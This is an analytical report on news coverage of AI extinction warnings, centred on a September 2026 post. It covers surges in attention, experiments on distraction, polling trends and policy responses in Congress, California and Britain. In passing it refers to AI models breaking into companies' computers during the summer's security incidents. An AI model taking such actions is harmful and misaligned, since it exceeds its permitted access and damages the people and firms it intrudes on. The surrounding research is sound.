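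A cascade can start with something as small as which accounts happened to share a post in its first hour. That would explain why similar warnings can have very different results, but it also makes the theory hard to disprove, since almost any large surge looks like a cascade afterward. Researchers could test it by counting the stories that reported new information and those that only repeated or reacted to earlier ones. Growth in only the second group would support the theory. In Coxon's case, some of the follow-up was new, such as Hubinger's estimate of the risk, so repetition can't account for all of the coverage.

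The July letter is the most useful comparison because it came after opinion on data centers had turned, after a serious security incident, and with support from current staff. Unlike the letter, Coxon explicitly claimed that everyone could die within a few years, was a single person whom television could interview, and had immediate agreement from a senior colleague. Those differences probably helped start the surge, and self-reinforcing attention probably made it larger. But with only one surge of this size, nobody can tell how much each contributed or rule out that luck played a large part.

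### Warnings compared with model releases and incidents

Model releases can increase the total amount of AI news more than warnings do. ChatGPT is the clearest case. Ryazanov and colleagues found a sixfold increase in monthly articles that began around its release, four months before the pause letter. The increase was a lasting change in the baseline rather than a short surge.

Releases seem to affect the emotional tone of coverage much less. Paluch (2026), in *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, examined 14,752 articles from 14 American outlets, including articles published in the month before and the month after the releases of GPT-1, GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Tone fell by a statistically significant amount only after the release of GPT-3. None of the three releases reliably changed the balance between positive and negative language about the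 future. The search required the exact phrase "artificial intelligence", so it may have missed articles that mentioned only ChatGPT.

Government decisions also cause surges in news about AI risk, though the stories may not mention extinction. Shen traced some peaks to policy events such as the passage of the European Union's AI Act, American executive orders and voluntary safety commitments by technology companies.

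Warnings by people probably cause the largest surges in coverage of catastrophe claims, but this is partly a result of how that coverage is defined. Every full report of Coxon's post contains a catastrophe claim, whereas a report that a model broke into another company's computers may not. A fairer comparison would measure all coverage of each event and then record how much of it included a catastrophe claim. Incidents may also have a delayed effect by making a later warning more believable. A researcher who attributed each story to the most recent event would then credit Coxon's post with coverage that the summer's break-ins had helped to cause.

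### Whether coverage settles at a higher level

A small permanent increase can add more coverage than a large surge. If the newspapers in the example settled at 30 catastrophe stories a day instead of returning to 20, they would publish 3,650 extra stories in a year, nearly three times as many as the surge added.

Coverage can return to its old level even after several years of heavy reporting, as it has on other subjects. The New York Times published just over 100 articles a year about deadly force by police in the decade before 2014, and 705 in 2014, when an officer killed Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri. Coverage stayed high for a couple of years and then fell, until the murder of George Floyd in 2020 raised it to 1,525 articles.

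The size of the first reaction to an event may help predict later attention. *Dynamics and Biases of Online Attention* (2016) found that early views of an air crash's Wikipedia page predicted the lasting level of attention well for high-impact crashes but not for low-impact ones. The number of deaths had no clear relation to how quickly attention faded. It is uncertain how far these findings apply to a warning, which may be followed by new evidence, new warnings or nothing.

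There is good evidence of a lasting rise in AI coverage only for broad categories, such as Shen's count of articles on AI risks of every kind. No comparable series shows whether coverage of catastrophe claims fell back after the spring of 2023. OpenAI had faded from television by April 2024, which suggests that attention can drop quickly, though this is coverage of a company rather than of catastrophe claims.

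The September 2026 surge offers a better chance to find out. If coverage decayed as in the invented example, the excess would have dropped below one story a day after about 37 days, in mid-October. A count still well above the August level in November would then suggest either a higher baseline or new events. To distinguish them, researchers could exclude the days just after major announcements and check whether ordinary AI stories had become more likely to mention extinction. They should also use a baseline from before the summer's security incidents, since coverage may already have been rising when Coxon posted.

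## Effects on public concern and on attention to other harms

Critics of catastrophe coverage mainly complain that it draws attention away from present harms and that it panics the public. Researchers have tested parts of both claims, mostly with data from 2023 and 2024.

### The distraction argument

The complaint that stories about AI catastrophe distract from other harms predates ChatGPT. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* worried that stories about superintelligence, though important, might distract people from more pressing issues. A *Nature* editorial made the same case in June 2023, weeks after the extinction statement, and concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial). Lennard (2026) repeated the complaint in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from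 Real, Existing Harms of AI*, six days after Coxon's post. She found it suspicious that company heads were warning of extinction just as opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set the argument out in steps:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion toward future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
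2. If it has those effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from those harms.

The argument is valid, but Swoboda and colleagues doubt most of its premises. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Executives have dominated policy debates in other industries too, usually by playing down dangers, as tobacco companies did. A company that frightens politicians about the future also risks stricter rules now. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

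They accept that some tradeoffs exist. Removing biased material from training data, for example, addresses a present harm but might do nothing to prevent extinction. Their replies mostly show that the argument lacks evidence, not that it is false. One of the paper's authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

A simpler version of the complaint, which doesn't assume hype or lobbying, is that attention is limited, catastrophe claims take up some of it, and that attention would otherwise have gone to present harms. The last premise is doubtful, because a story about extinction could just as easily replace one about a product launch.

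### What Hoes and Gilardi found

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether warnings of extinction make readers less concerned about present harms. Its three online experiments involved 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

One group read five headlines and opening texts about existential threats from AI. A second group read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' texts would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

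The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and that many tests would normally produce three or four false positives even if the headlines had no effect.

| Rating | First test | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* (February) | +0.25* |
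| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Only the 0.42-point fall looks like distraction. It narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction and did not recur in June. The June results make a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. However, half of the May participants were British and none of the June participants were, so the effect could differ between the two countries.

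In the June experiment, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read, but rated the two about equal in impact. Few people would consider biased decisions as bad as the end of humanity, so many participants may not have been using the scale to compare the two kinds of harm.

Hoes said in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" reducing alertness to present problems. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further, arguing that concern about one AI danger usually accompanies concern about others. The February result fits that idea because the existential headlines also made immediate harms seem more plausible, but the June result was too weak to confirm it.

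### Newsroom space and legislators' time

Participants in these experiments could rate every harm highly, but front pages and committee calendars have limited room. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, concludes that the results are evidence against individuals being distracted from other harms, but leave open the effect on institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

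The control group read nothing, so the experiments tested the effect of adding five headlines about extinction, whereas an editor with limited space has to drop other stories to run them. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to rank harms, which is closer to the editor's choice because moving one harm up pushes another down. In their article, however, they judge the distraction claim by the ratings alone.

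To test crowding out in newsrooms, researchers would need daily counts of catastrophe stories and present-harm stories from the same outlets, before and during a surge. They could then calculate:

crowding out = fall in present-harm stories ÷ rise in catastrophe stories

Suppose catastrophe stories rise from 20 to 200 a day while present-harm stories fall from 100 to 82. Dividing the 18 lost stories by the 180 added ones gives 0.1, so newspapers lose one present-harm story for every ten catastrophe stories they gain. The other nine replace different news or add to the total. Researchers would also have to estimate a baseline for present-harm stories and decide how to count stories that cover both subjects.

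Nobody appears to have published counts that show directly whether warnings of AI catastrophe reduced coverage of other harms. The closest evidence is that coverage of other AI dangers grew faster than coverage of existential risk in the six months after ChatGPT's release, a period that included the pause letter. The warnings are therefore unlikely to have severely reduced coverage of present harms in those months, though those harms might have received even more coverage without them.

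Measuring how legislators divide their time requires separate data, such as the number of hearing hours on each subject. A committee could hold a hearing on human extinction from AI in place of one on biased hiring software even if newspapers covered both subjects equally.

### The panic claim and the Dutch study

The Center for Data Innovation (2023), a think tank, describes the second complaint as a "tech panic cycle." It argues that alarmists who want funding exaggerate the dangers of a new technology and set off a chain reaction of fear. In its account, the fear fades as people get used to the technology, but the media rarely correct the record. If this is right, news coverage should become more negative early in the cycle, public worry should rise, and people who see more of the coverage should worry more.

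Sociologists define a moral panic as a sudden rise in concern and hostility in which people broadly agree on a threat and exaggerate it. In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in the Netherlands during ChatGPT's first year.

The researchers surveyed the same panel repeatedly between January and October 2023, with 1,212 usable respondents at the start and 750 at the end. They asked respondents who had heard of ChatGPT how large its effect on society would be and whether it would make society better or worse. They also collected 2,056 Dutch news articles about ChatGPT from the same months. Software translated each sentence that mentioned ChatGPT into English and classified it as positive, neutral or negative.

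To link the two sets of data, the researchers estimated what each person had probably seen in the four weeks before each survey:

exposure = sum over all outlets of (days a week the person uses the outlet × its ChatGPT articles × their average tone)

Tone ran from −1, if every sentence about ChatGPT was negative, to 1, if every sentence was positive. Suppose a person reads one newspaper five days a week and checks one news site every day. If the newspaper ran 20 articles with an average tone of −0.2 and the site ran 10 with an average tone of 0.1, the person's score would be (5 × 20 × −0.2) + (7 × 10 × 0.1), or −13.

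The researchers found no clear sign of a moral panic. News coverage of ChatGPT rose and then declined, and the share of negative sentences fell. Survey respondents rated ChatGPT's expected effect on society from 1 (worse) to 7 (better). The average dipped from 3.58 to 3.32 in March and April, around the time of the pause letter, but returned to 3.59 by the last survey. Part of the dip may have come from a change in who answered, because many people first heard of ChatGPT in those months.

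People exposed to more news about ChatGPT were more likely to learn of it between surveys. With other characteristics held at their averages, the predicted probability was 54 percent for people with high exposure and 45 percent for those with low exposure. But neither the amount of strongly worded coverage nor its tone had a detectable effect on how large or how harmful respondents expected ChatGPT's influence to be.

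The exposure scores were based on what people said they usually read, and someone who reads a newspaper daily may skip every article about AI. That imprecision could hide a small effect on opinion, although the scores were good enough to detect an effect on awareness. Dubèl and colleagues also point out that because no panic occurred, they could not test whether the media drive a panic when there is one. The study was about ChatGPT in general, so it can't rule out that extinction warnings in particular frighten people.

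### Polls on extinction over time

Comparable polls over many years are rare, as Our World in Data points out, because most surveys ask a question only once. The polling company YouGov has repeated one of the few exceptions, asking Americans how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth." The April 2023 poll had 20,810 respondents (YouGov 2023). The other figures come from YouGov (2023), MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* and YouGov (2025), and are mostly based on samples of 1,100 to 2,000 people.

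| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November to December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

Concern about extinction fell by ten points after the spring of 2023, then regained most of that loss. The fall is too large to be sampling error, but the rise in 2025 is close to the smallest change these samples can detect. If the warnings of 2023 raised concern about extinction, much of the effect had gone by the end of 2024. Over the same three months of 2025, the share of Americans who were very concerned about deepfakes rose from 58 to 63 percent, so concern about extinction did not seem to be displacing concern about present harms.

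Poll answers about whether people are "concerned" about human extinction from AI are hard to interpret, because "concerned" can mean that someone considers extinction likely or only that it would be terrible. People also readily answer yes to questions about the end of the world. In an April 2023 survey, YouGov found that 44 percent of Americans considered AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 25 percent said the same about an alien invasion.

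The national figure can also hide differences between groups. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern among liberals rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while among conservatives it barely changed, from 45 to 44 percent. Coverage alone is unlikely to explain this difference unless the two groups saw very different news or reacted differently to the same news.

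Concern has not grown steadily on broader questions either. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that 38 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in 2022 and 52 percent in 2023. The figure has stayed between 50 and 52 percent in every survey since, including the one in June 2026. In Gallup surveys (2026), the share who believed AI does more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026.

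### Before and after September 2026

Several polls taken after Coxon's post found majorities worried about human survival. The table sets two of them beside earlier polls.

| Poll | Date | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | AI is likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| The Argument | May to June 2026 | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Politico | September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity | 63% |
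| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | They are concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

The first figure comes from SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) and the second from Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) and Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported the Politico result.

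The Argument's 27 percent and Politico's 63 percent come from polls that asked different questions, and The Argument surveyed only registered voters, so the gap between them does not show that alarm more than doubled over the summer. Even the two earlier polls, both taken before the surge, differ by 26 points. Headlines exaggerated the change further. Landymore (2026) covered the Politico poll under the title *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, which equates seeing a moderate risk with terror.

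Public concern barely changed in the best comparison with identical wording. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in late September that 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. That question covers all kinds of harm, so someone could become more afraid of extinction without changing their answer. Fifty-two percent were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent were more worried about autonomous AI.

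Even a clear rise in public concern in September would not show that the coverage caused it, because the summer's break-ins by AI models could have alarmed people directly and also made editors more interested in Coxon. Other worries about AI were already growing. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). The surge in coverage also led pollsters to ask more questions about extinction, so there are far more results from after it than before.

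Researchers could get closer to an answer if a survey was already underway on September 8. People interviewed just before and just after the post would have lived through the same summer, so a sudden difference in their answers would probably be due to the post and its coverage. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi make some effect likely, since reading five headlines raised perceived danger by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But they measured this soon after people read the headlines, so their results don't show whether the effect lasted a month.

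### Attention without lasting engagement

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that people who agree AI might kill everyone usually do nothing about it, and that expert warnings get news coverage but little lasting public engagement. As evidence, they point out that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the first AI Safety Summit. Searches for "AI regulation" rose noticeably only in August 2025, after news reports linked chatbots to suicides.

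They offer three psychological explanations: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives.

The researchers also tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, three for each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall but ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

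This method measures only relative appeal, so a message can rank last and still persuade people. It also doesn't measure whether people who find a message compelling later sign a petition or call a representative. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public on AI, so they have an interest in finding messages that work.

Coxon's 2026 post warning that AI could kill everyone drew more than 100 million views, which weakens the part of the paper's argument that says people reflexively turn away from reminders of death. But the warning was also more concrete than most earlier ones, and the paper's theory would predict that this helps.

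The claim about lasting engagement is harder to dismiss. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 77 percent of Americans wanted companies to slow down or stop developing powerful AI, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans preferred slowing development to stopping it. But agreeing with a pollster takes little effort, and SmarterArticles observed in October that people were reading the warnings and then going back to their chatbots.

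A better measure is whether people rank AI above other problems. In The Argument's poll, only 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their top two issues, and 25 percent thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two. That poll ended three months before Coxon's post. If the share naming AI in response to the same question were still near 6 percent several months after the surge, that would be strong evidence for Trippenbach and colleagues' view, while a large and lasting rise would count against it.

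## Coverage and government action

Politicians sometimes respond to a catastrophe claim within hours, but the speed doesn't show that news coverage caused the response, and few responses become law. To judge how much coverage matters, researchers need to know how it could reach officials, what those officials were already doing, and what else happened at the same time.

### Routes from coverage to policy

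Officials may learn something new from news stories. In April 2023, the technology investor Ian Hogarth warned about "God-like AI" in a Financial Times article that went viral. The British government made him chair of its AI taskforce that June, and he gave evidence as chair to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in September, according to the committee's *Large language models* (2023). Omaar, an analyst at a technology think tank, cited the same article near the start of a statement to Chuck Schumer and other US senators. The article may have helped Hogarth get the job, but he had invested in AI companies and co-written an annual report on the field for years, so the government might have chosen him anyway.

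Politicians may also take coverage as a sign of public concern. A senator who sees extinction discussed on every news channel may assume voters are worried, regardless of polling.

Advocates can use coverage to promote proposals they have already prepared. The political scientist John Kingdon argued that governments act when a recognized problem, a ready solution and favorable politics come together, which he called a policy window. A surge in coverage could help open one. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that in Britain, the campaign group ControlAI drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it. It was a private member's bill, a type that rarely becomes law.

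Advocates can also reach politicians without news coverage. Lord Fairfax thanked the campaign group ControlAI for helping with a speech on superintelligence, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026). The MP who opened a Commons debate in December 2025 thanked two people from another campaign group, PauseAI, in a speech published by Westminster Brief.

Journalists may be following what governments do. A hearing on AI produces stories about the hearing, so coverage and policy activity can rise together even if legislators learned nothing from the news.

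### How a lead-lag test works

Researchers can look for the direction of influence with a lead-lag test, which asks whether earlier coverage helps to predict later policy activity. They count both every week and estimate an equation such as:

policy activity this week = constant + a × policy activity last week + b × coverage last week + error

The equation includes last week's policy activity because legislators who are busy with AI one week will probably be busy with it the next. If b, the coefficient on coverage, is clearly above zero, coverage helps predict policy activity better than past policy activity does alone. Statisticians call this Granger causality. They then swap the two variables to see whether policy activity also predicts coverage.

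Suppose that a is 0.5 and b is 0.02, and that newspapers publish 100 extra stories in one week. The equation predicts two extra speeches in Congress the following week, then one, then half of one, and so on. The total is:

total effect = 100 × 0.02 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 4 extra speeches

Granger causality measures prediction, not causation. Suppose a company releases a powerful new model. Newspapers report it the next day, while a Senate committee needs three weeks to arrange a hearing. After several such releases, coverage will predict hearings in the test, even if the senators learned of every release directly from the company. Researchers can control for releases and security incidents, but only those they know about and can measure.

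Journalists write about a summit in the weeks before it opens, so coverage rises before the event that prompted it. Using the date a government announced the summit reduces this error.

Outside AI, *The Causal Link between News Framing and Legislation* (Sheshadri, Hang and Singh, 2018) found that news coverage helped predict later federal legislation in a Granger causality test. It also found that periods with many similar articles tended to precede changes in public attention. The test does not establish the causal link claimed in the title, since a disaster could produce both the similar articles and the law.

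An experiment would be more convincing. Gary King and colleagues persuaded dozens of mostly small American news outlets to publish stories on chosen subjects in randomly selected weeks, then measured the effect on social media discussion. The random timing helped separate the effect of coverage from that of outside events. A similar experiment could measure the effect on statements by legislators, though creating a surge in coverage as large as the one in September 2026 would be hard.

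### Schiff's tests of Congress and the New York Times

The most relevant test for AI is *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024), by the political scientist Daniel Schiff. He used three sets of data from 2017 to 2019: 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles that mentioned artificial intelligence. He used lists of keywords to identify messages about innovation, ethics and competition with other countries.

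One set of models compared two groups at a time within the same week. The table shows how much one group's output rose above its weekly baseline when the other's rose by one standard deviation. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5 percent level.

| Subject | Congress, when Times coverage rose | Times, when Congress tweeted more |
|---|---|---|
| All AI | +13.1%* | +8.5%* |
| Innovation | +18.0%* | +9.0%* |
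| Ethics | +13.6% | +6.1% |
| Competition | +3.7% | +1.2% |

The effects are small in absolute terms. The 13.1 percent increase is 0.87 extra tweets a week from all of Congress. The percentages may also be too high, because they use baselines of 6.66 congressional tweets and 18.56 articles a week, while Schiff's totals work out to about 9.5 and 37. With the higher figures, the effects for all AI would be about 9 and 4 percent. The figures may differ because of how Schiff built the weekly series.

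These models compare events within the same week and can't show whose attention changed first, so Schiff also ran a lead-lag model that included all three groups and the two preceding weeks. The newspaper's effect on Congress was still positive, but its confidence interval included zero. Public tweets had a clearer effect and explained about 9 or 10 percent of the variation in congressional attention to AI. People who use the hashtag #AI are probably more interested in the technology than most voters, so this is weak evidence that Congress followed public opinion in general.

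Schiff warns that the models leave out elections and major events. They also have no category for catastrophe claims, and the data end three years before ChatGPT. The study makes it plausible that coverage modestly influenced what members of Congress said about AI. It can't show whether extinction warnings had the same effect, or whether tweets led to laws. Bruinsma and colleagues noted in 2024 that there was still little agenda-setting research on AI.

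### Counting extinction terms in legislatures

To test whether news coverage of catastrophe claims comes before or after politicians' discussion of them, researchers would need a regular count of the claims in speeches and hearings. No such count seems to exist for Congress or the British Parliament, although both publish searchable transcripts. The University of Helsinki's *Exploring parliamentary AI debates with computational text analysis* examined which words British MPs used alongside "artificial intelligence" from 2015 to 2022. Researchers could use the same approach to look for "extinction" or "loss of control", but they would have to read the matches to remove irrelevant ones.

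The nearest figures come from *What Washington says about AGI*, a January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. The post used Claude to search for public statements on AI by every member of Congress, and GPT-4o to score them. Claude found no substantial quotations from 151 members. Only about 20 seemed to take artificial general intelligence seriously, and about a third of those talked mainly about beating China. The members most concerned about existential risk were mostly Democrats.

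The author checked the published quotations but only a sample of the scores, and calls the results noisy. A member who worried only in private would also have scored zero. Still, the post gives a useful baseline from eight months before the Coxon surge. Repeating the scoring with the same models and instructions would show how many members have since begun to talk about extinction.

### After the warnings of 2014 and 2015

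The first surge in coverage led to little or no government action on extinction risk. In October 2016, 22 months after Hawking's BBC interview, the Obama White House published a report on the future of AI. The report concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy.

Governments did pay more attention to AI in general. In a separate study, Schiff reviewed 63 federal AI strategy documents from 2016 to 2020 and described a field of sweeping economic change "tempered by concerns about social and ethical risks." Rapid progress in machine learning explains those documents at least as well as anything Hawking or Musk said. In March 2016, for example, DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go.

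Autonomous weapons received more direct attention, but again the timing does not suggest that news coverage prompted it. Diplomats held the first United Nations expert meeting on them in May 2014, more than a year before the open letter calling for a ban, so the letter didn't start the talks, though it may have given them more publicity.

### The spring and autumn of 2023

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue that the idea of catastrophic AI has already shaped policy. They begin with the pause letter and the extinction statement, then point to a speech by Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, and to California's SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most powerful models. They have the order of events right, but several government actions in 2023 were underway before the warnings.

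The US Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings began on May 16, 2023, eight weeks after the pause letter and two weeks before the extinction statement. The letter could have influenced them, but so could ChatGPT, which was less than six months old. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach 2026), a study of the hearings, found that participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Several of the people who gave warnings in the news also testified, including Altman at the first hearing and Amodei and Bengio in July.

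The hearings covered much more than extinction. In *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI*, Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, listed workers, children, consumers and national security as priorities for legislation.

The extinction statement probably helped Prime Minister Rishi Sunak to explain a decision that was already taking shape, although the timing looks more suggestive of influence in Britain than elsewhere. Sunak announced the AI Safety Summit on June 7, eight days after the statement. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes the summit's purpose as addressing existential risks. Officials could hardly have planned an international summit from nothing in eight days. The government had already announced its AI taskforce in March and given it £100 million in April, and Sunak had met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis on May 24, six days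 before all three signed the statement.

Von der Leyen's speech to the European Parliament on September 13 contains the clearest trace of a particular warning, because she quoted the extinction statement. The statement almost certainly influenced her words, though a speechwriter could have found it without reading any news coverage. The statement had less influence on Europe's main AI law, the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

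President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, five months after the statement. It required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, and also dealt with discrimination, privacy and jobs. The White House had published principles for AI in October 2022 and obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading companies in July 2023. The order therefore continued existing work, although the year's warnings may have strengthened the section on powerful models.

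Some legislators have explained how the warnings affected them. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman, who said that as long as thoughtful people like Hinton worried about the end of humanity, "I don't think we can afford to ignore that." Beyer was also studying for a master's degree in machine learning, so he didn't depend on newspapers to learn about AI. A year after the extinction statement, four senators led by Schumer, the majority leader, were still proposing to study how likely artificial general intelligence was and how much danger it would pose, according to a plan quoted in the same paper.

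### Failure, repeal and quiet success in 2024 and 2025

The Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement, helped draft California's SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to test them for safety, and made those developers liable for some catastrophic harms. Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported it, while OpenAI, Google, Meta and several California Democrats in Congress opposed it.

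The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He objected that it focused on the largest models, whether or not people used them in risky settings. The bill had famous supporters and national news coverage, but these were not enough to overcome his objections and the opposition of large companies in the state.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The Republican platform had promised this the previous July, so the election explains the repeal much better than any change in coverage does. The repeal removed rules on the most powerful models, which weakens two claims by Bareis and colleagues. They describe Trump's alliance with Musk as perhaps the most striking example of existential-risk thinking meeting political power. They also argue that Vice President JD Vance's ties to the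 investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped to put existential risk at the center of American policymaking, but Andreessen is a prominent critic of catastrophe claims.

By mid-2025, the race with China had become Congress's main concern about AI, according to the R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025*. Warnings about losing control of AI still came up, sometimes as part of that rivalry. At a House hearing on June 25, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight an army of rogue machines, then warned that China was trying to dominate artificial general intelligence (U.S. Congress, 2025). Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* described the lawmakers' grasp of the subject as unthinkable only months earlier.

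On September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53. It requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. The law cites catastrophic risk as a reason for these rules and defines it as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. SB 53 drew on their report and dropped the liability rules that companies had opposed most. This history explains SB 53 better than any known surge in catastrophe coverage does. Yudkowsky and Soares published their book on September 16, three days after the legislature had passed the bill. Earlier warnings may still have mattered, since without them there might have been no SB 1047 to revise.

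New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, which also regulates the most powerful models, in late 2025, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. In March of that year, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) had described regulation of catastrophic AI risk as slow to develop. By the end of the year, two large states had laws on the subject, without news coverage on the scale of September 2026.

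### Statements, bills and proposals in late 2026

Congress was active on AI before Coxon's post. In April 2026, a House roundtable on AI turned to existential fears, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft law of nearly 270 pages on the most advanced models. Legislators in 48 states had introduced 1,346 AI bills that year, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. By August 10, Rep. Casar's office had published a letter asking House Speaker Mike Johnson for hearings on the summer's security incidents, which it described as a possible early warning of a "much larger catastrophe."

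Within about 48 hours of the post, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", as Lichtenberg reported. BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) reports that Cruz pointed to legislation on "catastrophic risks" on the talk show *The View*. Cruz also said Musk had told him that AI had a 10 to 20 percent chance of destroying humanity, according to TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026). If Musk told him this before the post, Cruz already knew about the warning, and the surge mainly changed what he was willing to say in public or how many people asked him about it.

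Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action within three days (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Some promoted ideas they already had. Representative Ted Lieu, for example, was backing a bipartisan bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems. He had also privately suggested a special committee on AI, which Senator Ruben Gallego now proposed in public. Kingdon's theory would predict this, since advocates with a ready solution can act fastest when an issue gets attention.

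Party leaders were slower to act. The House had four working days left before the November election, and Johnson planned to use the next week for a bill on data centers. One senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," but still supported a special committee because it would spare staff the work of learning about AI. A legislator's call for action is therefore not always evidence that they believed the claim.

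Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act later in September. According to a November article in Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development and create a federal AI department. It had not become law by early December. Casar's August letter suggests that the summer's break-ins had already persuaded him to act, though Coxon's post gave the bill a much larger audience.

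President Trump, by contrast, said on September 10 that he had no concerns about AI causing extinction. *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) contrasted his response with European calls for limits. Three days later he blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated fears (CNA, *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI*, 2026). When Amodei called for slower development, Trump replied that AI would do "more good than bad" (Hagstrom, *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns*, 2026). He then called fears of imminent extinction a "hoax", according to Geo News (*Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'*, 2026).

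On September 29, after meeting AI executives, Trump called for "tremendous self-regulation", according to Raw Story's *Trump baffles with 'tremendous' claim after existential warning about AI* (2026). His tone had changed slightly, but he still left the decisions to the companies. News coverage meant he had to keep answering questions about AI catastrophe, but it had not persuaded him to support new rules.

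The companies were also lobbying. On September 9, OpenAI urged congressional offices to act, according to a Punchbowl News report cited by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The same article links Congress's interest to autonomous cyberattacks. A researcher who recorded only news stories and bills would miss both influences.

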